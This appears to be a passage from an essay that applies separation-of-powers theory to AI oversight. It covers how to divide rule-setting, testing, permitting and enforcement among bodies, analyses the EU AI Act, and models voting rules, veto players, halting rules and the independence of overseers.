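Ackerman is much less supportive of the American division of lawmaking between a president and a separately elected Congress. He argues that officials who answer to two rivals cannot survive on neutral competence, so they look for allies on both sides and among interest groups. Presidents respond by appointing loyalists. By his figures, an American president makes about 4,000 appointments, while a British prime minister appoints about a hundred members of the government and a small number of advisers. He also relies on interviews that Joel Aberbach, Robert Putnam and Bert Rockman conducted with politicians and officials in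 the United States and six European countries. American officials, unlike the Europeans, did not see their role as clearly different from a politician's.

That study dates from 1981, as Ackerman acknowledges, and the seven countries differ in more than their constitutions. Still, the mechanism is plausible for AI oversight. A testing institute whose director owes his job to the president and whose budget depends on Congress has a reason to phrase its findings to avoid offending either.

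In *A republican dispersion of powers*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2020) also prefers parliamentary government, but for a different reason. He compares lawmaking to publishing. In a parliamentary system such as Australia's, the governing party is normally the single author of a law, so someone who dislikes an Australian AI law knows whom to blame. Courts, independent agencies and campaigners act as editors who can demand changes. In the American system, any member of Congress can be an author and every other member an editor, so a proposal may change beyond recognition before it leaves Congress.

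### Many powers, none of them fully independent

The criminologist John Braithwaite thinks the tradition has focused too narrowly on the state. Its thinkers feared kings, so they divided public power and left private power undivided. He would divide both and give up the hope that each power can be fully independent.

Cohen and Suzor, who apply Braithwaite's ideas to AI companies, quote his ideal of "many semi-autonomous powers recursively checking one another". A semi-autonomous body is independent enough to do its own job and take some part in the work of others, but not so independent that nobody can scrutinise it. In one of Braithwaite's examples, from drug manufacturing, if a production manager wants to overrule a quality control manager's report of a problem, the chief executive has to sign the decision. This requirement forces the three of them to discuss the problem and makes it hard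 for the chief executive to claim later that he never knew, although the signature does not by itself stop a bad batch.

An AI developer could require the same signature when its managers want to release a model over the objections of a red team, a group that attacks the model to find its weaknesses. Cohen and Suzor also suggest checks from outside the company. Government departments that buy AI systems can write public commitments into their contracts and monitor whether developers keep them. If AI engineering became a licensed profession, professional bodies could take away an engineer's licence for cutting corners.

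OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows why a single powerful check may be weaker than it looks. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. After employees threatened to leave and investors applied pressure, Altman soon returned and most of the board resigned. Cohen and Suzor observe that a body with the power to remove another has no formal reason to explain itself, and this board never gave a clear and specific reason to the people whose support it needed. Braithwaite's network of smaller checks might have brought the disagreement into the open earlier, though that is a guess about one unusual company.

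### Where the three approaches disagree

The table sets out what each approach would suggest for the six functions.

| Function | Waldron | Ackerman | Braithwaite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | The legislature, in general terms, before a case arises | The legislature sets principles and regulators write the detail, with public participation | Public bodies, with companies and professions adding their own rules |
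| Gathering information | Officials, under a published rule | Regulators who have shown that they understand the subject | Several bodies inside and outside the company |
| Testing | Officials whose results feed into a hearing but do not replace it | Professional staff whom politicians cannot lean on | Company and outside testers who can challenge each other |
| Permitting or stopping | Officials applying the general rule to the case | Regulators, subject to court review | A named person who must answer objections before deciding |
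| Enforcing | Officials, after a hearing | Regulators, while the integrity branch watches for corruption | Regulators, customers and professional bodies |
| Judging disputes | An independent court | Courts, which also review how regulators made their rules | Courts, along with other places to bring a challenge |

Braithwaite and Waldron disagree most about whether oversight bodies' work should overlap. Braithwaite wants bodies to take part in each other's work, because that is how they find out what to object to. Waldron sees a risk of contamination, because a tester who also helps decide on release may start to view the model as someone who has to announce the decision would. These views can be partly reconciled by letting bodies overlap in gathering information and testing, where a second opinion takes little effort and often catches mistakes, while keeping rule-making and judging strictly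 apart.

Ackerman and Waldron disagree about rules written by regulators. Waldron accepts that a legislature may pass a general strategy and leave an agency to develop the rules, but he notes that this makes the stages hard to match to the traditional branches. Ackerman thinks the traditional branches are the problem. His view is more convincing for AI, because tests specified in a statute would be obsolete before the first case. But it depends on regulators knowing their subject, and he admits that officials around the world produce many documents showing that they do not.

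Ackerman and Braithwaite also differ on how to protect overseers. Ackerman wants constitutional guarantees that prevent politicians from depriving a watchdog of money or threatening its members' careers. Braithwaite relies more on having many overseers, since an attack on one leaves the others in place. This protection is weaker if they all get their money from the same source.

### Two designs made for AI

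Some recent authors have used constitutional theory to design oversight for AI. Two of their proposals differ on who holds power that needs checking and who may authorise its use.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They trace five kinds of power among the four: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They claim that systems which screen job applicants or decide on loans now have effects that used to require an organised human institution, but not that these systems are conscious or deserve rights. Drawing on federalism and the separation of powers, they propose several centres of authority, with checks among all four actors.

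Existing states would have to create these four bodies. The proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, because federalism and checks and balances need a government that can share power. It relies on checks among the four bodies to keep any one of them from absorbing the others.

That protection is weakest between AI and enterprises. A company that builds a model can retrain it, copy it or switch it off. If a model monitored its own developer on the public's behalf, the developer would control both sides of the check, and the four actors would really be three. The model could count as a separate power only if someone outside the company controlled it. An AI system's power is a good reason to put checks on it, but does not give it a mandate to check anyone else.

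The paper is more persuasive about timing. It argues that lawmakers keep treating AI as something familiar, such as a product or a platform, and so focus on how companies deploy it, after the important design choices have been made. Of the six functions, information gathering and testing should therefore start during development.

Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, start from the opposite end, with communities. They draw on Protestant political thought of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, including Johannes Althusius, who wanted self-governing German communities to live together without giving up their identities. Their three principles are:

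- **Covenant:** the people and their representative institutions must lawfully delegate any public power that an AI system exercises.
- **Consociation:** authority belongs to many communities at once, each with its own standing to consent or refuse.
- **Resistance:** individuals may refuse systems that impose moral assumptions on them, and a credible threat of interference is enough, without proof of harm.

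Under this design, the overseers include existing bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils. A tenant council could reject software that a housing authority wanted to use to choose tenants. Mei and Broyde would treat the conditions attached to federal money as an offer that a local government may decline. The right to refuse prevents a central body from absorbing the others.

Refusal works well against a system that a community would otherwise have to live under. It does little about the model in the hypothetical dispute, because an attacker can still use the model against a hospital in a city that refuses to use it. A poor city may also be unable to turn down federal money, even if it has the right to. A tenant council cannot test a model, so it would still depend on some larger body for three or four of the six functions. The covenant proposal is best read as a design for one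 function, permitting or stopping, when public bodies want to use AI on identifiable people.

### The six functions in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides oversight between the European Commission and national authorities. In broad terms, the Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and national authorities oversee AI systems, which are products that may contain such a model. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring.

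| Body | Where its mandate comes from | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, which set it up in 2024, and the Act | Monitors general-purpose models, evaluates them and prepares enforcement | It is part of the Commission |
| AI Board | National governments, which send one representative each | Advises the Commission and coordinates national authorities | It cannot bind either |
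| Scientific panel | The Commission, which selects the independent experts | Advises the AI Office and can issue formal warnings about models | It cannot make the Commission act |
| Advisory forum | The Commission, which appoints members from industry, civil society and universities | Gives the Commission and the Board outside views | It only advises |
| National market surveillance authorities | National law, as the Act requires | Investigate AI systems and can order them off the market | They have little direct reach over the underlying models |
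| National fundamental rights authorities | National law on matters such as equality | Obtain documents about high-risk systems and ask for tests | The Act gives them no power to stop a system |

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, set the main rules in the AI Act. They also let the Commission amend some details, such as the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Parliament or the Council can block a change to that threshold. Standards bodies supply further detail for high-risk systems.

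The AI Office receives information about general-purpose models, and national authorities receive information about AI systems. Developers do most of the testing of their own models. After consulting the Board, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies or if there are signs of systemic risk. It can bring in outside experts for this, including members of the scientific panel.

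A provider can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. After release, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

For general-purpose models, the Commission updates detailed rules, gathers information, tests and stops models, and enforces the rules. Only making the basic law and giving the final judgment are clearly outside its role. The Commission has an indirect democratic mandate, since the European Parliament approves the commissioners and can dismiss them as a group. But it also runs programmes to build Europe's AI industry, so it has a stake in the success of some of the companies it oversees.

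By Waldron's standard, the Commission's many roles would be a fault, but starting the duties before enforcement would not. The duties on providers of new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, companies could study the rules and sign a code of practice, drafted by independent experts with the AI Office's help, as one way to show compliance. That year resembles the period Waldron wants for new rules to settle in.

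Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, insist on access to a model for an evaluation, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Before that date, the Commission could not fine a company under the Act for refusing to cooperate. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

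Two months of enforcement is too short a period to judge how the Commission will use these powers. Before it can fine a provider, it has to send its preliminary findings and consider the reply, and any court case comes after that. A reviewer should first check whether the Commission takes earlier steps, such as demanding documents and evaluating models, as readily against European developers as against American and Chinese ones.

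The scientific panel is the body most worth strengthening. Pettit's test for an independent agency is how far the body that appointed it can resist its judgments, formally or in practice. The panel may warn that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Commission may then decide to do nothing. If the Commission had to answer each warning in writing and publish the answer with any security details removed, the panel would be a better check without unelected experts gaining a veto. This duty would also suit Braithwaite's approach, since the Commission would have to explain its reasons to people able to judge them.

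### Signs of a bad division

A function may have no body responsible for it. Several EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their market surveillance authorities, which left companies and complainants there without a clear body to turn to. Gaps also appear when a law gives a body a task without the means to do it, such as a duty to test models but no right of access to them. A reviewer can find most gaps by asking, for each of the six functions, which office is responsible, which section of law empowers it and how many staff do the work. If the developer handles a function itself, that function has no public overseer.

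One body may both write the rules and judge its own application of them. The Commission comes close to this with general-purpose models, because it issues guidance on what the Act means, helped to produce the code, judged the code adequate and decides whether a provider has broken the law. Courts can review its decisions, but only when someone brings a case, and a provider has no reason to challenge a decision that was too lenient. It would help if people outside the companies could also ask for a review, or if the Commission staff who write the guidance were separate from those who run the investigations.

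Two bodies may each wait for the other to act. In the AI dispute, the regulator might wait for the institute to report a danger while the institute waits for the regulator to request a test, and both would be acting properly. The Act covers a version of this problem, in which a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model inside it. The authority can then ask the AI Office for help, and the Office has 30 days to hand over whatever it considers relevant. A deadline like this imposes little burden and removes most excuses for delay, but it works only if the law also specifies what happens when a body misses it.

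## Deciding who prevails when oversight bodies disagree

Dividing the work of oversight reduces disputes but cannot prevent them all. In the hypothetical AI dispute, the president might order the regulator to permit the model's release on the same day the legislature votes to forbid it.

### Two elected bodies and no principle to rank them

A clash like this between two elected bodies is what Linz called dual legitimacy, and he thought presidential government was especially prone to it. His argument, which he set out in an essay of 1985 and again in *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), runs roughly as follows:

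1. Voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so each can claim to speak for the public.
2. Each serves a fixed term, and neither can remove the other over a disagreement about policy.
3. The president can stay in office without the support of other parties, so he has little reason to form a coalition with them.
4. A president without a majority cannot pass his programme, and the legislature cannot replace him with someone who could.
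5. No democratic principle settles which of them should prevail. The deadlock tempts one side, or the army, to end it by unconstitutional means.

A parliamentary system has an answer, because the legislature can dismiss the government in a vote of no confidence.

The history of presidential democracies seems to support Linz. At the rates of breakdown between 1946 and 2002, the expected lifespan of a parliamentary democracy was 58 years and that of a presidential one was 24, according to Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy*. The 18 main countries of Latin America, where presidents are the norm, have 9 percent of the world's population but went through 37 percent of the changes between democracy and dictatorship in that period.

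Cheibub accepts these figures but rejects Linz's explanation. If Linz were right, presidents would rarely form coalitions, presidents without a majority would fail to pass laws, and their countries would be the ones where democracy collapsed. Cheibub finds that coalitions are less common under presidents than in parliamentary systems but more common than Linz's theory predicts. Presidents who govern with a minority pass their laws about as well as those with majority coalitions, and presidential democracies have survived whether or not the president had a majority.

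He argues that Latin American democracies broke down because their armies were used to ruling, and that they would have been fragile under prime ministers too. Democracies that follow a military dictatorship tend to be short-lived whatever their constitution, and presidential democracies are more likely to follow one.

This explanation is less secure than his criticism of Linz. Cheibub offers some evidence for it but says he was more concerned with stating the theory precisely than with testing all its implications. An earlier comparison by the political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues had found that presidential democracies collapsed sooner even among countries with the same kind of previous dictatorship. Later research has mostly gone against Linz, though. Hicken and Mickey (2021), in *Constraining Presidents*, cite a review in which fewer than 30 percent of studies linked presidentialism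 directly to democratic breakdown. In the same newsletter, Cheibub counted signs of democratic erosion between 2000 and 2020 and found slightly more per presidential country (24) than per parliamentary one (21).

Others hold that the details of the constitution matter more than the choice between a president and a prime minister. Mainwaring and Shugart (2017) mostly agree with Linz about presidentialism as countries usually practise it, but think it can work well where the president has little power to make law and the legislature has a few disciplined parties. Doyle, in *Breakdown, Cooperation, or Backsliding?*, describes later work that also blamed presidential systems that give the president excessive powers. Cheibub doubts even this, because a president can use strong lawmaking powers to organise a majority, much as a prime minister does.

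Linz and Cheibub disagree about whether dual legitimacy destroys democracies. Cheibub gives no democratic principle for ranking the president above or below the legislature, and the lack of one is the problem for AI oversight. A disagreement over one AI model is unlikely to bring down a constitution, but it could easily leave the model's status undecided for months. Hicken and Mickey add that long stalemates also do political damage, because people tired of ineffective government start asking for a stronger president.

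The two sides therefore need to accept a rule before a dispute begins, when neither knows which position it will take. The same is true of disputes between a national government and the states, which some constitutions settle by preemption, meaning that national law overrides state law.

### When joint agreement disciplines politicians

Linz saw conflict between elected bodies as a danger, but voters benefit from it in the economic model in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997). The model treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which specifies who will decide but not what they should decide. Politicians can use this freedom to keep public money or favours for themselves (economists call these rents), and voters can punish them only by refusing to re-elect them.

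Having several elected politicians does not solve the problem. Acemoglu (2017), in *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy*, models a version with three legislators from three districts. One of them, chosen at random, proposes a budget and needs one other vote to pass it. Voters in the other two districts compete to have their legislator included, since they would otherwise have no influence, and they end up asking for no local spending. Taxes rise to the maximum, and the proposer's district gets all the local spending. If the legislators value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, they keep a seventh of all revenue. If they value it at only 50 percent, they keep 60 percent of revenue, because they worry less about losing office.

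A simplified calculation with invented figures shows what separating powers can add. Suppose the government can raise up to 100 a year, and politicians value income in any year 70 percent as much as income the year before.

1. **One body controls everything.** A politician who takes all 100 loses the next election and gets nothing more. If he takes an amount *r* every year and stays in office, he gets *r* + 0.7*r* + 0.49*r* and so on, which adds up to *r*/0.3. This is worth at least 100 only if *r* is 30 or more, so voters have to tolerate rents of 30 a year.
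2. **Two bodies can each draw on the budget alone.** Each now compares *r*/0.3 with taking everything the other leaves, which is 100 − *r*. The two amounts are equal when *r* is about 23, so voters have to tolerate about 46 in total. They are worse off than with one body.
3. **One body proposes the size of the budget, the other proposes how to spend it, and both must agree.** The politicians who propose the size have little to gain from a large budget, since the others would direct the extra money. Voters can therefore get them to hold it down to, say, 60. Even if the two bodies then conspired to take all of it, they could gain only 60, so voters have to tolerate rents of only 18.

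*Separation of Powers and Accountability*, a companion paper by Persson, Roland and Tabellini, warns of the problem in step 2, which economists call a common-pool problem because each body takes from a shared fund and bears only part of the loss. Requiring both bodies to agree prevents this, but it doesn't protect voters if the bodies want the same thing. They can then conspire before they set the size of the budget, raise the full 100 and share the proceeds, and voters would be back to tolerating 30. The check works only if the bodies have conflicting interests and need each other's consent.

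A second AI oversight body adds little protection unless developers need permission from both bodies and the two have different interests. If a developer can get permission to release a model from either the safety regulator or the ministry of trade, it will apply to whichever is more lenient, so oversight is weaker than it would be with one body. Requiring permission from both would prevent this, but it would still achieve little if both bodies wanted the developer to build its next data centre in the capital. It would achieve more if the ministry answered for economic growth and the regulator answered for accidents.

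Persson and colleagues also argue that separating powers helps voters get information. A regulator that expects the ministry to press for a release has a reason to publish the evidence against the release, and the ministry has a reason to point out flaws in that evidence.

Checks can have a drawback that this model leaves out. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) point out in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that voters have sometimes removed checks willingly. In 1999, 72 percent of those who voted in Venezuela approved a constitution that strengthened President Hugo Chávez and abolished one of the two legislative chambers. In Ecuador, 64 percent voted for more presidential power in 2008, as did 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009.

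Acemoglu and colleagues argue that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe. A president who can take public money has less use for a bribe. If a legislature stops him from taking any, even a modest bribe is worth a lot to him, and a rich minority can afford it. Poor voters may then prefer a president who steals but also raises taxes on the rich. The argument applies to countries with weak institutions, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the three presidents never made it in their speeches, though the presidents did complain that an oligarchy controlled the legislature.

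AI developers have far more money than the officials who oversee them, so the warning is relevant even in countries with stronger institutions. Requiring a second signature on a permit adds little protection if a developer can win over both signatories with the prospect of a well-paid job. A constitution with separate branches also does not always contain more checks than a parliamentary one. Robinson and Torvik, in *Endogenous Presidentialism*, assume that presidents have more power over their own coalition than prime ministers do. If so, a president may face less resistance from allies than a prime minister would.

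### Veto players and gridlock

Requiring joint agreement also makes policy harder to change. The political scientist George Tsebelis analysed this using the idea of a veto player, an actor whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. The difficulty depends on both the number of veto players and how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose the law gives outside testers 30 days with a new model before its release. The regulator wants 60 days and the legislature wants 90, and each prefers periods closer to its ideal. The regulator will accept anything between 30 and 90 days, since all of these are closer to 60 than the current 30 is. The legislature will accept anything between 30 and 150 days, so the two can agree on any period between 30 and 90 days.

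A third veto player who wants 75 days changes nothing, because he would accept every change the other two would. One who wants 20 days would block all of those changes, because he prefers keeping 30 days to adding even one more. So a designer considering a new veto should ask what its holder is likely to want. Adding a body that always agrees with an existing one creates little gridlock but also provides little additional check.

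In a passage Cheibub quotes, Tsebelis connects gridlock to Linz's argument. A legislature can replace a parliamentary government that cannot act, but where leaders serve fixed terms, the pressure for change may lead somebody to remove them unconstitutionally. Cheibub's findings suggest that deadlock alone seldom leads to such a removal.

Gridlock over new AI statutes leaves existing law in place, which benefits developers if they don't yet need legal permission to release a model and preserves the requirement if they do.

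### Rules for settling a disagreement

A rule for resolving disagreements can apply before a decision takes effect or afterwards. Gratton and Morelli distinguish preventive vetoes from legal scrutiny and elections, which come after a decision. Preventive vetoes are more useful where a mistake would be hard to undo, but they also delay decisions that nobody would have regretted.

The simplest rule makes one body supreme. If the legislature always wins, decisions can be quick and easy to attribute, but the legislature gains a monopoly of legitimacy. A narrower version makes different bodies supreme on different subjects, so that the institute decides whether a test was valid and the regulator decides whether to permit a release. This works until the bodies disagree about which subject a question belongs to. If the president calls the model a matter of national security and the legislature calls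 it a matter of commerce, somebody still has to choose between them.

Joint approval means neither side can bypass the other, and Persson and colleagues show why that can be valuable. But the side that is happier with the existing situation can hold out for concessions, perhaps on something unrelated to AI. Joint approval is best for rare, high-stakes decisions that can wait, such as changing what counts as an acceptable risk.

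A delaying veto lets one body postpone a decision without blocking it for good. The British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them anyway. The Lords get time to publish their objections and change people's minds, while the Commons keeps the final decision. If the Commons has already made up its mind, it can wait out the delay. Near the end of a parliament's term, a delay may defeat a bill because there is no time left to pass it again.

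This rule suits unelected experts particularly well. An institute that could postpone a model's release for 60 days, but only if it published its objections, could force a public argument about the model without claiming a mandate to settle it. A year would be too long, since a newer model might replace the delayed one by then.

A supermajority override lets one body block a decision unless an unusually large majority of another body insists on it. Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override the American president's veto, so 34 senators can sustain it if all 100 vote. The president can therefore prevail even when most legislators are opposed. An override succeeds when opposition is broad enough to include members of the president's own party, which seldom happens where party loyalty is strong. If the threshold were three fifths, the president would need the support of 41 senators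 instead of 34.

The two sides can also refer the dispute to a third party. A court is well suited to deciding which body had the legal power to act, but less suited to deciding how much risk the public should bear. According to Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge*, re-election lets the public discipline its officials, but it also tempts them to pander to public opinion and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. If most voters want a cheap AI model for screening job applicants and the model is unfair to a small group, a judge who does not face re-election may be better placed to protect that group. But voters would also have no way to remove such a judge if the judge's views on AI were eccentric.

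Referring the dispute to citizens is appealing when both sides claim to speak for them. A referendum can show what a majority thinks of one policy, which a general election cannot. But whoever words the question gains a lot of influence over the answer, and a referendum is too slow for a decision about a single model.

Expiry dates instead limit how long a decision lasts. If permission for a model ends after two years, those who opposed it can challenge it again with two years of evidence. But whoever wants the arrangement to end can win by doing nothing. Three American surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 and stayed expired because the House of Representatives and the Senate passed different renewal bills and never agreed on one.

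A statute can combine several of these rules. For the hypothetical model, it could give the regulator 30 days to decide and allow the institute one 60-day delay with published reasons. Three fifths of the legislature could then overturn the regulator's decision, and a court could check that each body had stayed within its powers. Any permission would last two years. The president would influence the outcome through his appointments to the regulator and his part in passing the statute, but he could not settle the case by order.

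### A hypothetical calculation with three bodies

The voting rule affects how much power each body has and how often their joint decision is wrong. Suppose an agency (A), a legislative committee (L) and an expert body (E) each vote on whether a developer may release a model. The figures in this example are invented.

One way to compare voting rules is to list the minimal sufficient coalitions, the groups that can approve a release together but not if any member is missing. If approval takes any two votes from A, L, and E, these are A with L, A with E, and L with E. If it takes A plus at least one other, they are only A with L and A with E.

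The Banzhaf power index, named after the lawyer John Banzhaf, turns such lists into shares of voting power. It counts every group that can approve a release and asks which members are critical, meaning that the group could no longer approve without them. When the rule requires A plus at least one other, three groups can approve:

- A with L, where both are critical.
- A with E, where both are critical.
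- All three together, where only A is critical, because either L or E could leave.

A is critical three times, and L and E once each. Dividing by the total of five gives A three fifths of the voting power and L and E one fifth each.

Suppose that each body votes to approve an unsafe model 20 percent of the time and to block a safe one 10 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Under the any-two rule, an unsafe model gets through if exactly two bodies are wrong (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6 percent) or all three are (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent), for a total of 10.4 percent. If approval requires A plus at least one other body, an unsafe model gets through only if A and at least one of L and E are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 7.2 percent. The probability of blocking a safe model can be calculated the same way.

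| Votes needed to approve | Who can block | Power of A, L, E | Unsafe models approved | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | 1, 0, 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Any two | Any two | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| A plus at least one other | A, or L with E | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 7.2% | 10.9% |
| All three | Any one | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The any-two rule approves fewer unsafe models and blocks fewer safe ones than leaving the decision to A. Requiring all three bodies to approve stops nearly every unsafe model but blocks more than a quarter of the safe ones. The any-two and all-three rules have the same Banzhaf index, so the index measures how the bodies share power but not how hard it is for them to use it.

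On accuracy alone, requiring A's vote plus at least one other is never the single best rule here. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and 100 of them are unsafe. Moving from the any-two rule to unanimity stops about 10 more unsafe models and blocks about 219 more safe ones, or roughly 23 safe models for each unsafe one. Moving from the any-two rule to A plus one stops about 3 more unsafe models and blocks about 73 more safe ones, which is the same ratio before rounding. If stopping an unsafe model is worth blocking more than 23 safe ones, the designer should require all three votes. If it is worth blocking fewer, the any-two rule would be better than A plus one. The argument for giving A a veto therefore has to be that A is more accurate than the others, or that voters can hold A to account.

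The bodies' competence matters as well as their number. Suppose the committee has no technical staff and in effect votes at random, while A and E are as accurate as before. The any-two rule then approves 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones, the same as if A had decided alone. The committee's vote makes no difference when A and E agree, and its random vote settles the outcome when they disagree.

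The assumption that the bodies make mistakes independently matters even more. If all three rely on the same test data from the developer, and those data are misleading for 20 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, they will always vote the same way. Every rule in the table, whether it requires one vote, two or three, then approves 20 percent of unsafe models and blocks 10 percent of safe ones. The Banzhaf index stays the same, although the developer's data now determine every vote.

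Real bodies would probably fall between these extremes. If their mistakes were shared in half of all cases and independent in the rest, requiring all three votes would let through 10.4 percent of unsafe models, 13 times as many as with full independence, and would still block about 19 percent of safe ones. Giving the expert body its own access to the model might therefore reduce mistakes more than adding a fourth body that reads the same documents.

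### Stopping and restarting while bodies disagree

Disputes between oversight bodies take time to settle, and what happens to the AI system in the meantime can affect who prevails. Public budget disputes illustrate this. When the US Congress and the president fail to agree on funding, parts of the government close, whereas in some other countries the previous year's budget continues. The side that minds a shutdown less has an advantage in the American negotiations that it would not have if spending continued.

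Whether an AI system should keep running depends partly on whether anyone already relies on it. Keeping an unreleased model off the market for another month delays its benefits, but nobody loses a service they already have. Switching off a model that hospitals use to detect intruders in their networks could expose them to the attacks the overseers fear. A designer might therefore choose to hold back an unreleased model until the bodies agree. For a model already in use, a partial halt may be safer, such as removing its access to certain tools or refusing new customers while existing ones keep the service.

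Sometimes an AI system must be stopped before its oversight bodies can agree. There is a good argument for requiring fewer bodies to stop a system than to restart it, because an attack on a hospital may do permanent harm, while a short pause usually does not. It also helps if a body other than the one that approved the system can stop it, because the approving body may be slow to admit a mistake. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator, which had certified it.

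Suppose three oversight bodies vote independently, and each votes to stop an unsafe system 80 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If any one of them can order a halt, they will stop 99.2 percent of unsafe systems but also 27.1 percent of safe ones. Requiring two votes lowers these figures to 89.6 percent and 2.8 percent.

Making an AI system easy to halt is dangerous mostly when restarting it is difficult. If one body can halt a system but every body must agree to restart it, the body that ordered the halt can turn a pause into a permanent ban. In practice, it would have a monopoly of legitimacy over AI, even if the statute required the bodies to share power. A regulator close to one developer could use this power to keep a competitor's model off the market, and legislators could use it to extract unrelated concessions.

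A time limit would solve most of this problem. Any one body could halt a system for 14 days, after which the halt would end unless a second body voted to extend it. If nobody changed their mind during the 14 days, the initial halts would still catch 99.2 percent of unsafe systems, and only 2.8 percent of safe ones would stay off for longer. However, 9.6 percent of unsafe systems would start running again because only one body had recognised the danger. The pause is most useful if the bodies run new tests during it, since voting again on the same evidence would not catch those systems.

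The body that orders a halt should also have to state in writing what evidence would justify a restart, so that it can't keep changing its demands. It should not be able to order a second halt on the same evidence, or it could renew the 14-day halt indefinitely. A court could decide whether the evidence was really new, if it could rule within days.

None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it. The overseers can order the developer to stop offering the model, but other people can keep using their copies. The statute should require more overseers to consent before such a release, because no later vote can reverse it.

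## Keeping overseers independent of those they oversee

Votes, vetoes and deadlines work only when each oversight body decides independently, and developers, ministers and presidents sometimes have reasons to prevent that. For example, a rule that lets a regulator halt an AI system for 14 days achieves little if the developer can persuade a minister to dismiss the regulator on the second day.

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Officials serve fixed terms, courts can overrule them, and few of them decide anything important alone. Braithwaite uses the example of a jury, because twelve people are harder to corrupt than one. For AI oversight, institutionalised distrust means that overseers justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide in groups, hold limited powers, answer to courts and work in the open.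 A designer can adopt these principles without suspecting any particular overseer. Some of the principles conflict, because overseers who serve briefly have less time to learn a difficult job.

### Appointment

Whoever appoints an overseer can choose someone who already agrees with them and never have to pressure that person. The usual protections are to have one body nominate and another confirm, to divide the seats among several appointing bodies, and to stagger terms.

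The length of members' terms can determine whether a president appoints a majority of a commission in one four-year term. Suppose a commission has seven members with seven-year terms, and one seat comes up each year. The president will appoint four of the seven, a majority. With nine members and nine-year terms, the president will appoint only four of nine and will need a second term to appoint a majority.

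Longer terms also mean that a president elected to change AI policy has to work with a commission that earlier presidents chose. If two bodies have to agree on each appointment, seats can stay empty for months, which helps anyone who wants to keep the commission from acting. A reviewer can assess the commission's independence by checking where members worked before they joined and where they go after they leave. If most come from the largest developers and return there, the commission is probably not independent of them.

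Group decisions help only if the members can disagree. The EU's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. That makes it harder to corrupt the decision by bribing or pressuring one person, but two people with the same training looking at the same screen will often make the same mistake.

### Removal

The threat of dismissal also affects overseers who keep their jobs. Cohen and Suzor consider protection from arbitrary dismissal critical, and the history of company ethics bodies supports their view. Twitter and Google each created a body that they could end at will. Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed hands, and Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members.

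Cohen and Suzor suggest borrowing protections from other fields. A statute can require a company to have a particular kind of overseer, as European data protection law does with data protection officers. Shareholders or an independent committee, rather than managers, can appoint the overseer, and whistleblower laws can protect employees who report a problem.

Such protections also cover overseers who are lazy or wrong. A compromise is to allow dismissal only for stated causes, after a hearing, and by someone the overseers do not oversee. Somebody then has to define the causes, and court disputes about them may last months.

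Dismissals that follow unfavourable findings are the clearest sign that overseers lack independence. A company can also keep its overseers but stop consulting them, which protection from dismissal does not prevent. Many members of the AI ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resigned after the company failed to consult them about Taser-equipped drones for schools.

### Money

Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million for a safety audit and earns $40 million a year from advising the same developer. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the advisory work by ten percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $4 million, twice the audit fee. Financial auditors have faced this problem for decades, and many countries restrict the other services they can sell to a client they audit. Cohen and Suzor want similar limits for AI auditors, along with periodic rotation.

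Rotating auditors stops them from counting on repeat business, but a new auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and few organisations can test the most capable models. Changing the lead staff every few years, but not the firm, would preserve more knowledge of the systems, though the firm could still lose income if the developer replaced it.

The state can fund a public overseer through a levy on all large developers at a rate fixed in advance, so that the industry pays without choosing who examines it. Ackerman's proposal of a guaranteed share of government revenue would protect an overseer from politicians too, but the legislature would lose an easy way to rein in a wasteful body. Reviewers should worry if a regulator's budget falls after an unfavourable report, or if an auditor has never failed a paying client.

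### Information

An overseer with a secure job and its own budget may still see only what the developer chooses to show. Cohen and Suzor accept that some of this dependence is unavoidable. External auditors rely on a company's internal auditors, and central banks base some stress tests on the banks' own models.

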